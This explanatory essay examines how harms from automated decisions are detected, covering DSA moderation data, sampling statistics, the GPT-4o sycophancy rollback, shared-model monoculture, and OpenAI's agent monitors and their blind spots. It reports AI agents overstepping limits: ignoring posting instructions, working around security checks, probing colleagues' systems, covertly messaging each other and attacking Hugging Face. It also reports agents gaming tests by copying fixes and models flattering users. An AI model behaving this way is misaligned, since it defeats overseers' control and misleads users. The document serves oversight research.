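All these remedies work only if someone knows about the harm and objects. A platform can leave a post up but show it to fewer people, which users call shadow banning. The author still sees the post as usual, and a low number of views can have many other causes. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a statement of reasons for this too, and the Appeals Centre began accepting such disputes in March 2026. But users depend on the platform to disclose the restriction, since only the platform knows how many people would otherwise have seen the post.

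When a platform deletes evidence of war crimes, the people most harmed may never have had an account. A video of an execution can break a rule against violent extremism and also be the best record of who fired. The person who filmed it may be dead or in hiding, and the victim's family and a future prosecutor may not know it existed. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts that its reports had cited as evidence of abuses and found that about 11% were no longer available. Some users may have deleted their own posts. Human Rights Watch could count the missing posts only because it had kept the links, and nobody can count the videos that software removed before any investigator saw them.

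Platforms also harm people by leaving posts up, especially in languages their software handles poorly. If a post in Slovak urges violence against Roma people, its readers may approve of it and the people it threatens may never see it. Approval is an unreliable sign that something is harmless, since some users also give high ratings to chatbot conversations that harm them. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, points out that platforms' uneven support for languages other than English left some communities more exposed to misinformation during the pandemic.

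In these cases an organisation can complain on other people's behalf. The Slovak association digiQ reported hateful posts to the platforms and took their refusals to the Appeals Centre. Most of the posts were in Slovak and had either escaped the automated filters or gone unassessed. Where the centre could review the material, it agreed with digiQ 84% of the time. This is good evidence of a recurring gap in moderation, but it isn't an error rate for Slovak posts, because digiQ chose which ones to report.

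The centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar organisations, and knows of only a handful that they carried out. Thomas Hughes writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that most of the offending posts are still online. Hughes runs the centre and has an interest in platforms following its rulings. Still, the outcome resembles Robodebt, where pooled complaints revealed the pattern long before anyone with the power to stop it did.

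### A billion decisions in a database

The Act also requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database, whether or not anyone complains. The European Commission opened this Transparency Database in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls it revolutionary compared with audits and companies' own reports, because anyone can analyse the individual decisions as they come in.

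The entries were hard to trust. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined all 353 million that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days and found widespread inconsistencies. X, formerly Twitter, had more than any other platform. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but recorded none in the database.

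Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, studied 1.58 billion entries from the same eight platforms between March and October 2024, around the European Parliament elections, and checked whether the data had improved since the first 100 days. In those 100 days, platforms on average gave a catch-all reason, that the content fell outside the scope of their service, for 42.7% of entries, compared with 41.0% a year later. That reason can cover anything from nudity to a restriction on age or language. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

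Some entries were impossible, such as the more than 12,000 decisions TikTok reported on a single day about content that, by its own dates, had not yet been posted. X reported that people made 99% of its decisions without software, and that they acted on the same day the content appeared. This is hard to believe because most of X's entries concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are difficult to spot by eye.

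Platforms had told regulators that they were taking special measures for the elections, but Tessa and colleagues found no meaningful change in the number or speed of their decisions. The measures may have had little effect, or the database may be unable to show them. LinkedIn was the one clear exception. In September 2024 it removed a burst of comments posted about 45 days earlier, between the election and the vote for the Commission's president. The researchers could connect these to the election because LinkedIn had labelled them as harmful to civic debate or elections. Facebook's removals also jumped later that month, but its explanation was too vague for the researchers to tell what had happened.

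So far the database has made it possible to count moderation decisions, but it has made little of the harm visible. An entry records that a platform removed something and the reason it gave, but doesn't include the post, so nobody can use it to check whether the removal was right. The database also has no entry for a Slovak post that a platform should have removed but didn't. Researchers have mostly exposed bad reporting. The evidence of wrong decisions came from Meta's sampling, from appeals and from outside reviewers who could see the posts. A regulator could combine these methods by drawing entries at random and requiring platforms to show the posts to independent reviewers who read the language.

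### Error rates or individual cases

Platforms reply that they make too many decisions to consider each one carefully, and that critics should judge them by their error rates. Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022) quotes the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who argues that moderation will always involve mistakes, so people should debate how many to tolerate and which kinds are least bad.

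Much of this is right. We can't tell from Ryan's story whether Instagram is becoming more or less accurate, and a platform that removes less to avoid wronging people like him will leave more real abuse online. Reviewing every removal would also be expensive. Meta's figures for July to September 2025 imply roughly 490 million removals, and reviewing each one for a minute would take about 18,000 full-time staff.

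But an error rate depends on what the company divides by. For that same quarter, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted. Both figures count the same mistakes, and the second is smaller mainly because it divides them by all posts, including the hundreds of billions that Meta had no reason to remove.

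A single accuracy rate also combines removals made under very different rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals in the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Facebook acts against hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than ten million posts that incite violence. A platform that removed 300 million posts for spam, 95% of them correctly, and ten million for incitement, half of them correctly, would have an overall accuracy of 93.5%. It would still have wrongly deleted five million posts about violence, possibly including the war footage that investigators need.

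The average also gives a deleted holiday photo the same weight as a false accusation of child abuse. Scale is a weak excuse for the second kind of error. About 230 full-time reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the 635,000 accounts that Meta removed over sexualised content involving children and finish in three months. They would still make mistakes, as the moderator who confirmed Ryan's ban apparently did, so Meta would also have to tell each user which post it objected to.

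## How rare or small a harm a statistical check can find

Meta could estimate its wrongful removals from a sample because about one removal in ten was wrong. A sample of 1,000 removals would contain about 100 mistakes. If only one removal in a million had been wrong, the same sample would almost certainly have contained none. Short calculations can show how rare or slight a harm a check can find, whether people or AI models do the checking.

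### A million clean transcripts

Suppose a company picks n of its AI agent's transcripts at random, checks them perfectly and finds no misbehaviour. If the true rate of misbehaviour is r, each transcript has a 1 − r chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so at the usual 95% confidence level the company can rule out rates above about 3/n, but not lower ones.

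If a million sampled transcripts are all clean, the limit is three in a million. If the agent handles a billion sessions a year, 3,000 of them could still be bad. A rate of one in a million, or 1,000 bad sessions a year, would produce a clean sample more than a third of the time.

An imperfect check raises the limit to 3/(n × recall). With a recall of 50%, a million transcripts without an alert are compatible with as many as 6,000 bad sessions in a billion. The company can apply this correction only if it knows the check's recall, which it can measure only for kinds of misbehaviour it already has examples of. If the check can't recognise a new kind at all, its recall for that kind is zero, and a million transcripts without an alert give no information about how common it is.

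When a check finds only a few cases, it gives only a rough estimate of how often they occur. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 AI models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all of the models failed the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%.

### Small shifts and large groups

To detect a slight lean, like that of the retailer's refund agents, an analyst has to compare a group using the old system with a group using the new one. If p is the share of people who have a bad outcome and d is the change to detect, each group needs about 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² people. With a multiplier of 16, the analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people, because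 the random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the group's size.

Suppose 10% of users have some bad outcome (p = 0.10) and a new model raises this by a tenth of a percentage point (d = 0.001). To detect this, each group needs 1.44 million people. Across a billion users, the same increase would harm a million people. An increase a tenth as large would require 144 million people in each group and would still harm 100,000.

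An analyst who knows which users are affected needs data on far fewer users. If the whole shift falls on 1% of users, their rate of bad outcomes has doubled from 10% to 20%, and about 200 of them in each group are enough to detect it. A trial with 20,000 people in each group would include that many. But an analyst who has to guess, and tests 100 subgroups, should expect about five of them to show a change by chance.

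### Ninety real alerts in ten thousand

When misbehaviour is rare, even a monitor that checks every session can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose one session in 100,000 is bad, and the monitor catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. Ten million sessions include 100 bad ones, of which the monitor flags 90. It also flags about 10,000 good ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

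At ten minutes each, the alerts would take one full-time reviewer about a year, which a large company can easily afford. Keeping the reviewer attentive would be harder, because someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time.

The company could set the monitor to flag fewer sessions, but it would then miss more bad ones. It could instead have a second monitor recheck the alerts. If the second monitor had the same 0.1% false alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, about ten false alarms would remain. If it instead wrongly flagged half of the first monitor's false alarms, 5,000 would remain.

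### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's trial of the update had failed to stop it, though the fault was neither rare nor small. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

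OpenAI had combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI went with the users' ratings instead.

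The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the new version won its trial because users came back more often. It also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway to favour engagement. This differs from OpenAI's account, in which hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and the company failed to recognise a hint. If The Decoder's account is right, it would fit the view that institutions decide what is found.

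A larger trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the model, and flattery can make people like a model more. With a hundred times as many users, OpenAI would only have been more confident in the wrong conclusion. Counting flattering replies would have required far fewer users. If their share had risen from 10% to 30%, for example, someone who counted them could have detected the change with about 64 conversations from each version. This is a mild example of the problem Christiano describes, where a system improves the number people measure while making what they wanted worse.

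OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem took about three days to detect, far less than the years that wrong rules lasted in Colorado.

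The speed was probably due largely to the change being sudden and obvious, as users could compare the model with the one they had talked to a few days earlier. If a model became slightly more flattering each month, users would have no such contrast. According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when its metrics are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testers, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but there won't be a test for the next unexpected fault, so the promise to act on testers' unease may be more useful.

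### When everyone uses the same model

When a company gives everyone the same model, auditors can't compare one decision-maker with another, as they could with disability judges. The model's mistakes can also fall repeatedly on the same people.

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will reject one suitable applicant in 1,000. If they use the same software with the same settings, all three will reject one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so none of them could detect the difference by auditing its own decisions.

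*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested a weaker form of sharing. The researchers trained models to predict different things about people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same people's records and others from separate samples. The models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often, though their overall error rates were almost identical. This concentration of failures barely showed when the researchers compared racial groups, so an audit by race could miss it. Sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects. In the image tests, models built on a shared model concentrated their failures on the same people less than models trained from scratch.

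Employers can lose too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, without an independent opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, both firms may choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if neither did. Each gains from a better ranking but leaves its rival a weaker set of candidates. The result applies when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the firms' own judgement, since a nearly perfect ranking would help both.

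*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes field data on 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose software scores people on how they play online games. On average, the software advised against 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, it advised against 10% all four times, whereas independent decisions at the average rate would have produced about 3%. Among those who applied for ten, it advised against 4% every time, again above chance. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was about what independent decisions would produce.

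The two studies covered different kinds of jobs and counted rejection differently, so shared software may not explain the whole contrast. The pymetrics data also don't show how many rejections were mistakes. But they do show that an average can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The Black rate was about 90% of the White rate, well above the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use. Yet in 10.6% of the positions that could be tested, the ratio fell below that threshold by more than chance would explain.

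Because the decisions came from software, the researchers could also get pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, so whether someone in this sample received only rejections depended partly on where they applied.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that employers still have to fill their vacancies, so shared software may change who goes without a job but not how many people do. In a simulated job market in Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, successful applicants even tended to get jobs they preferred when employers shared one model, because they had more offers to choose from. The objection is fair about total employment, but it does little to address the harm to someone whom every employer rejects for the same bad reason, and who has no successful application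 to suggest that the reason was bad.

Using several different models only partly restores the comparison, because different models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was right less often than the best single one.

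*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on what one assumes independent models would do. If one wrong answer is especially plausible, even models with nothing in common will often choose it. But the cause matters little to a company that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. In Chen's mathematics test, all 67 models failed together more than twice as often as predicted from their agreement in pairs. A company that multiplies two monitors' false alarm rates, as if their mistakes were unrelated, will probably underestimate how often both raise a false alarm.

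### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Testers may be able to predict some rare behaviour before anyone has seen it. An AI model can answer the same question differently each time, so one safe answer doesn't mean the next will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave several small models 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times.

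Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such hidden probabilities to forecast how a model will behave when it receives many more requests. They estimate each test request's chance of producing the behaviour, then look at how the highest of these chances rises as the number of requests grows.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

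The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a model needs more work, but when the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true risk could still be 1 in 100. The researchers never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, and they assumed that users would keep sending the same kinds of request.

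Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers that testers need. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, and correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as one hundredth of an answer. Five such answers in 500 would imply a rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on models that companies keep private. Small changes in a request's wording could also change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

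Both methods require somebody to define the behaviour first. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of sycophancy, for example, but OpenAI would have had to decide to look for it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids this requirement with a tool that highlights actions one AI agent takes much more often than others do. A person then judges whether those actions are a problem. The tool revealed that agents could pass a programming test by copying the original code from the project's history, which the test's designers had left accessible. Across three sets of agents' actions, finding the first confirmed case by random sampling took between 6 and 23 times as much work as finding it with the tool. The tool is much less useful when every agent misbehaves in the same way, because no agent stands out.

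### Keeping some people on the old system

A company can keep a comparison group by leaving some randomly chosen users on the older model for several months after a release. The company has to choose the users itself, because people who ask to keep the old model may differ from everyone else. A lender can get the same kind of evidence by approving a few applicants at random.

The group kept on the old model can be fairly small. When everybody else uses the new model, the comparison group is so large that the held-back group needs only about half the number given by the earlier formula, or 720,000 people for the tenth-of-a-point shift. If OpenAI had kept 1% of its 500 million weekly users on the old model, that group of five million would have been enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 10.04%. A smaller rise could still harm almost 190,000 people and would probably go undetected.

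Keeping the group for months matters because people change how they use a model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that users learn which tasks a model handles badly and stop giving it those tasks, so the first days of a trial may not reflect long-term use. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) notes that predicting long-term results from short experiments is already difficult when the subjects are human. A user who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot's approval might look satisfied in a two-week trial.

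Keeping some users on the old model costs money, and those users miss any improvements. They should still get urgent security fixes, and the company could end the comparison early if either group was clearly doing worse. A harder problem is that the comparison shows only what has changed. If the old model already flattered people, as the March version of GPT-4o reportedly did, the two groups could look equally healthy. The company also needs a measure of harm that it doesn't use to train the model, such as an independent survey of users. Comparing only thumbs-up ratings would have made the April update look like a success.

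The retailer with the refund agents could make the comparison with little human work. If it sent human clerks 800 of its 200,000 disputes a year, chosen at random, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting that the agents approve 45% of disputes where the clerks approve 50%.

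## Whether reading AI agents' transcripts reveals subtle misbehaviour

Developers of AI agents start with an advantage over welfare agencies in reviewing decisions. An agent that refuses a refund leaves a transcript of every step, and its developer can have another model read every transcript. A benefits officer who refuses a claim may leave one line in the file, and no welfare agency could afford a second official to go through every file.

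People can't do all this reading themselves. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators spent six days at the company and found roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to Semafor. Many contained millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

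### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. One of its strongest models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the sessions with access to everything the agent had seen, done and written in its reasoning. It graded what it found by severity, and the more serious alerts reached a human reviewer within 30 minutes. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and had read tens of millions of sessions.

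OpenAI found agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task, and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet. It had not found a real case of sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of the model's own) or sandbagging (performing badly on purpose). It concluded that the agents could be too eager to do what a user had asked, and saw no sign of motives beyond the task.

Motives are hard to read from a transcript. One agent received hundreds of requests for the time, probably from another program. It began replying with commands for the sender to carry out, such as deleting files. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation, but the agent may also have been trying to make the questions stop.

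The 0.1% of traffic that the monitor did not cover would be 20,000 sessions out of 20 million. These sessions were not a random sample, because they came mainly from custom or local setups. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), by two outside reviewers, reported gaps in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives an estimate of 75% to 94% for the monitoring's coverage of internal agent traffic, which may be a broader category than the coding traffic in OpenAI's March figure.

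OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every session that employees had reported independently. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that this tells us little about the monitor's recall (the share of misbehaving sessions it flags) if employees notice only the obvious cases. Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions, blatantly in 100 and subtly in 900, and employees report 20 of the blatant ones. A monitor that flags all the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones will have flagged all 20 reported sessions, but its recall is 10%.

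Estimating the number of missed cases from the overlap doesn't solve the problem. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch has tags. The method fails if the same fish are easy to catch both times. In the example, the monitor had already flagged all 20 of the employees' cases, which makes them equivalent to tagged fish, so the estimated number of cases it missed would be zero.

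A company can measure recall more directly by planting transcripts of misbehaviour and counting how many reach a person. GovAI wants companies to publish that count, because later filters can discard transcripts that the first monitor flagged. If the monitor flags 90% of the planted transcripts, a filter passes on 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what they see, the whole process catches about half. According to GovAI, Anthropic has published the share of planted transcripts that its monitor flags, but not the share that reaches human review.

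Testers can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists audits of current internal traffic alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Audits can find misbehaviour that nobody planted if people read sessions that the monitor passed, but they would have to read a great many to find a rare fault.

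### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When a limited group of staff began using the model, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's usual pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access.

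In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where the contest's instructions said to post them. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries cite it.

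In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to get them. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was working around a security check. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on transcripts, because the evidence was in plain words. But many safety controls check one action at a time, and OpenAI observes that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result.

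OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. A monitor that reads only the last hour of a session has a similar weakness, because that hour doesn't include anything the user ruled out in the first.

OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, wrote new tests based on the incidents and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, a model tried to get into other employees' computing environments for no good reason.

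The replay is weak evidence that the monitor will catch future faults. OpenAI gives no catch rate, the model did not always repeat its original behaviour, and a monitor designed in response to particular incidents ought to do well on them. OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. These failures came to light during a limited release under close watch, partly because they were conspicuous once somebody looked.

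### Finding behaviour that nobody has listed

OpenAI built those repairs around misbehaviour that people had already noticed. Hodoscope, the tool that compares groups of agents, is meant to help people notice it in the first place. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the need for it with agents that were supposed to fix a software fault. Some found the official fix in the project's stored history and copied it. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the action as not suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". This was a reasonable answer, because programmers often consult a project's history and the model had not been told that this one contained the fix. After reading a report of the problem, the model recognised the cheating.

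Hodoscope takes transcripts from at least two groups, such as different models attempting the same test, and splits them into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, giving what the agent did and its probable reason. It leaves out file and project names, so a code search is summarised in much the same way in any project. Hodoscope doesn't ask a model to decide which actions are suspicious.

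A second model turns each summary into a long list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and a standard statistical technique reduces each list to a point on a flat map. For each area of the map, Hodoscope estimates the density of one group's actions and subtracts the average density of the other groups'. Roughly speaking, if 2% of one agent's actions fall in an area and an average of 0.1% of the others' do, the difference is 1.9 percentage points and the area appears in red. A person then reads the original actions behind a few of the red points and decides whether anything is wrong.

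Hodoscope exposed copying on a programming test called Commit0, where the red area belonged to the model MiniMax-M2.5. After the test's maintainers removed the old code from the project history, that model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. Zhong and colleagues also used the tool to find cheating in two other sets of transcripts. Earlier work, some of it by two of the same researchers, had already documented the cheating in those sets. A reviewer who picks actions at random needs to check about 6, 29 and 91 actions to reach the first confirmed case in the three sets, but no more than about four when following the order Hodoscope suggests.

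Those random figures also show that the cheating was fairly common. Even in the hardest set, it made up 1.1% of the actions in its group. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in only a few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. The map is also a visual aid, not a statistical test. If one refund agent approves 45% of disputes and another approves 50%, and both write the same polite replies, a reviewer could easily overlook the difference in shading.

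Adding examples of known misbehaviour to a monitor's instructions can make it worse at detecting misbehaviour. When the researchers gave several monitors six examples of cheating, two older, weaker models got better at detecting it, but the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, got worse. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of honest transcripts, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks. This was one experiment, but a company that adds every past incident to its monitor's instructions should check that it hasn't made the monitor worse.

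### Harmful conversations that users liked

It is harder to write a rule against a chatbot agreeing too readily with a troubled person than a rule against copying an answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure this behaviour in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower people, meaning give them false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values.

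Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives and government agencies are plotting against him. It might tell a user that her partner is toxic and she should leave, or write a message that a user sends word for word to an ex-girlfriend. The researchers usually couldn't see what happened afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

A small model first removed conversations where the question was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To see what the flagged conversations had in common, the researchers had a model group similar ones and summarise each group, so nobody had to read users' private messages.

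Anthropic reports severe cases of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and of distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three types of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

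The exact rates are uncertain. In a test, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure accepts a "severe" rating for a case the human rated "moderate". There were about five moderate cases of distorted beliefs for every severe one, so if Claude had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would account for more than half of the severe total. The first screening also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would lower the rates.

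Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that people had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements, often with regret. One group of users made comments like "I should have listened to my own intuition". But people who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings.

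A company that relied on complaints would therefore hear from the man who regrets the message to his ex-girlfriend, but probably not from the woman whom a chatbot has convinced that her neighbours are spying on her. Her thumbs-up would count as evidence that the product works. The British families who lost child benefit could recognise the mistake because they knew they hadn't emigrated. Someone with a new false belief has no such fact to check against, because the mistake is in what they believe.

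The ratings don't prove that people liked the harmful part. Users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Someone in distress may have liked a reply for its warm tone. Still, a developer that trains a model directly on such ratings risks rewarding the harm, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues also tested a more carefully trained scoring model, of the kind developers use to decide which replies to reinforce. Choosing replies by its scores didn't much change how common disempowering ones were.

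Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, and the researchers couldn't separate these explanations. Keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the older model would have helped them do so.

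### What a monitor can't read

That study analysed each conversation separately. If someone follows Claude's advice and later regrets it, the transcript will look fine unless they return to the same conversation to say so. Anthropic says its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges, so they may miss patterns that develop over time.

Automated business systems can hide errors in a similar way. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system whose first step mistook one client for another with a nearly identical record. The later steps retrieved the wrong client's profile and applied the right rules to it, and every step passed its own check. Staff took several days to notice, and only because the pattern of decisions looked odd. In another system, the same question about someone's access rights got different answers depending on whether it came through a web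 page or from another program. Each channel looked acceptable until someone compared them. Pandey doesn't name the systems, so outsiders can't verify these accounts, but such errors would probably escape a monitor that reads one session at a time.

To find patterns across sessions, a company would have to link each person's conversations, which would make privacy harder to protect. Privacy already limits what outsiders can learn. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three research institutions each study about 250,000 conversations using a tool in which Claude answers the researchers' questions about each one. The researchers see only totals and summaries. Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

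The wording of the questions can produce false findings of harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find fault even with those where it behaved well. Claude also sometimes assumes the worst when it summarises conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the University of Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

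The tool can hide harm too. To protect individuals, it drops any category with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. If the minimum were 50 users, a new kind of misbehaviour that had affected 20 would not appear in the results. The pilot also excluded business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through the interface that companies use to build their own products. That probably leaves out a retailer's refund agent and many other agents that make decisions about people.

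The retailer could read its own transcripts, but it may not want to find that it owes customers money. Some outsiders are getting closer access to the developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These organisations could show whether OpenAI's monitors work, but they would need the retailer's figures to learn whether its agents refuse more claims than its clerks did.

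A monitor may also fail to recognise the same problems as the agent. OpenAI monitors its agents with its own models, and in the disempowerment study one Claude model rated conversations with other Claude models. If an agent has learned to treat flattery as good manners, a monitor trained on similar material may not flag it. OpenAI has several monitors read each session, including older models, but this helps only partly because different models often make the same mistakes. Human ratings, like those Sharma and colleagues used to test Claude's judgements, are a better check because people don't learn their standards from the same training data.

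Even a perfectly independent reader of the transcripts would miss the bias in the retailer's refund decisions, because detecting it requires comparing those decisions with the clerks' figures.

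## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers and discussed it in plain English, so people could see that something was wrong without a comparison group. OpenAI still took nine days to recognise the agents as its own. By then, its agents had been exchanging messages without permission for about ten weeks.

### From the first note to 20 July

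The agents were being trained or tested in computing environments that were supposed to keep them apart and, for many tasks, off the internet. But they all had access to the same internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent left the first message there on 12 May, asking other agents for a file it needed but couldn't get. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board.

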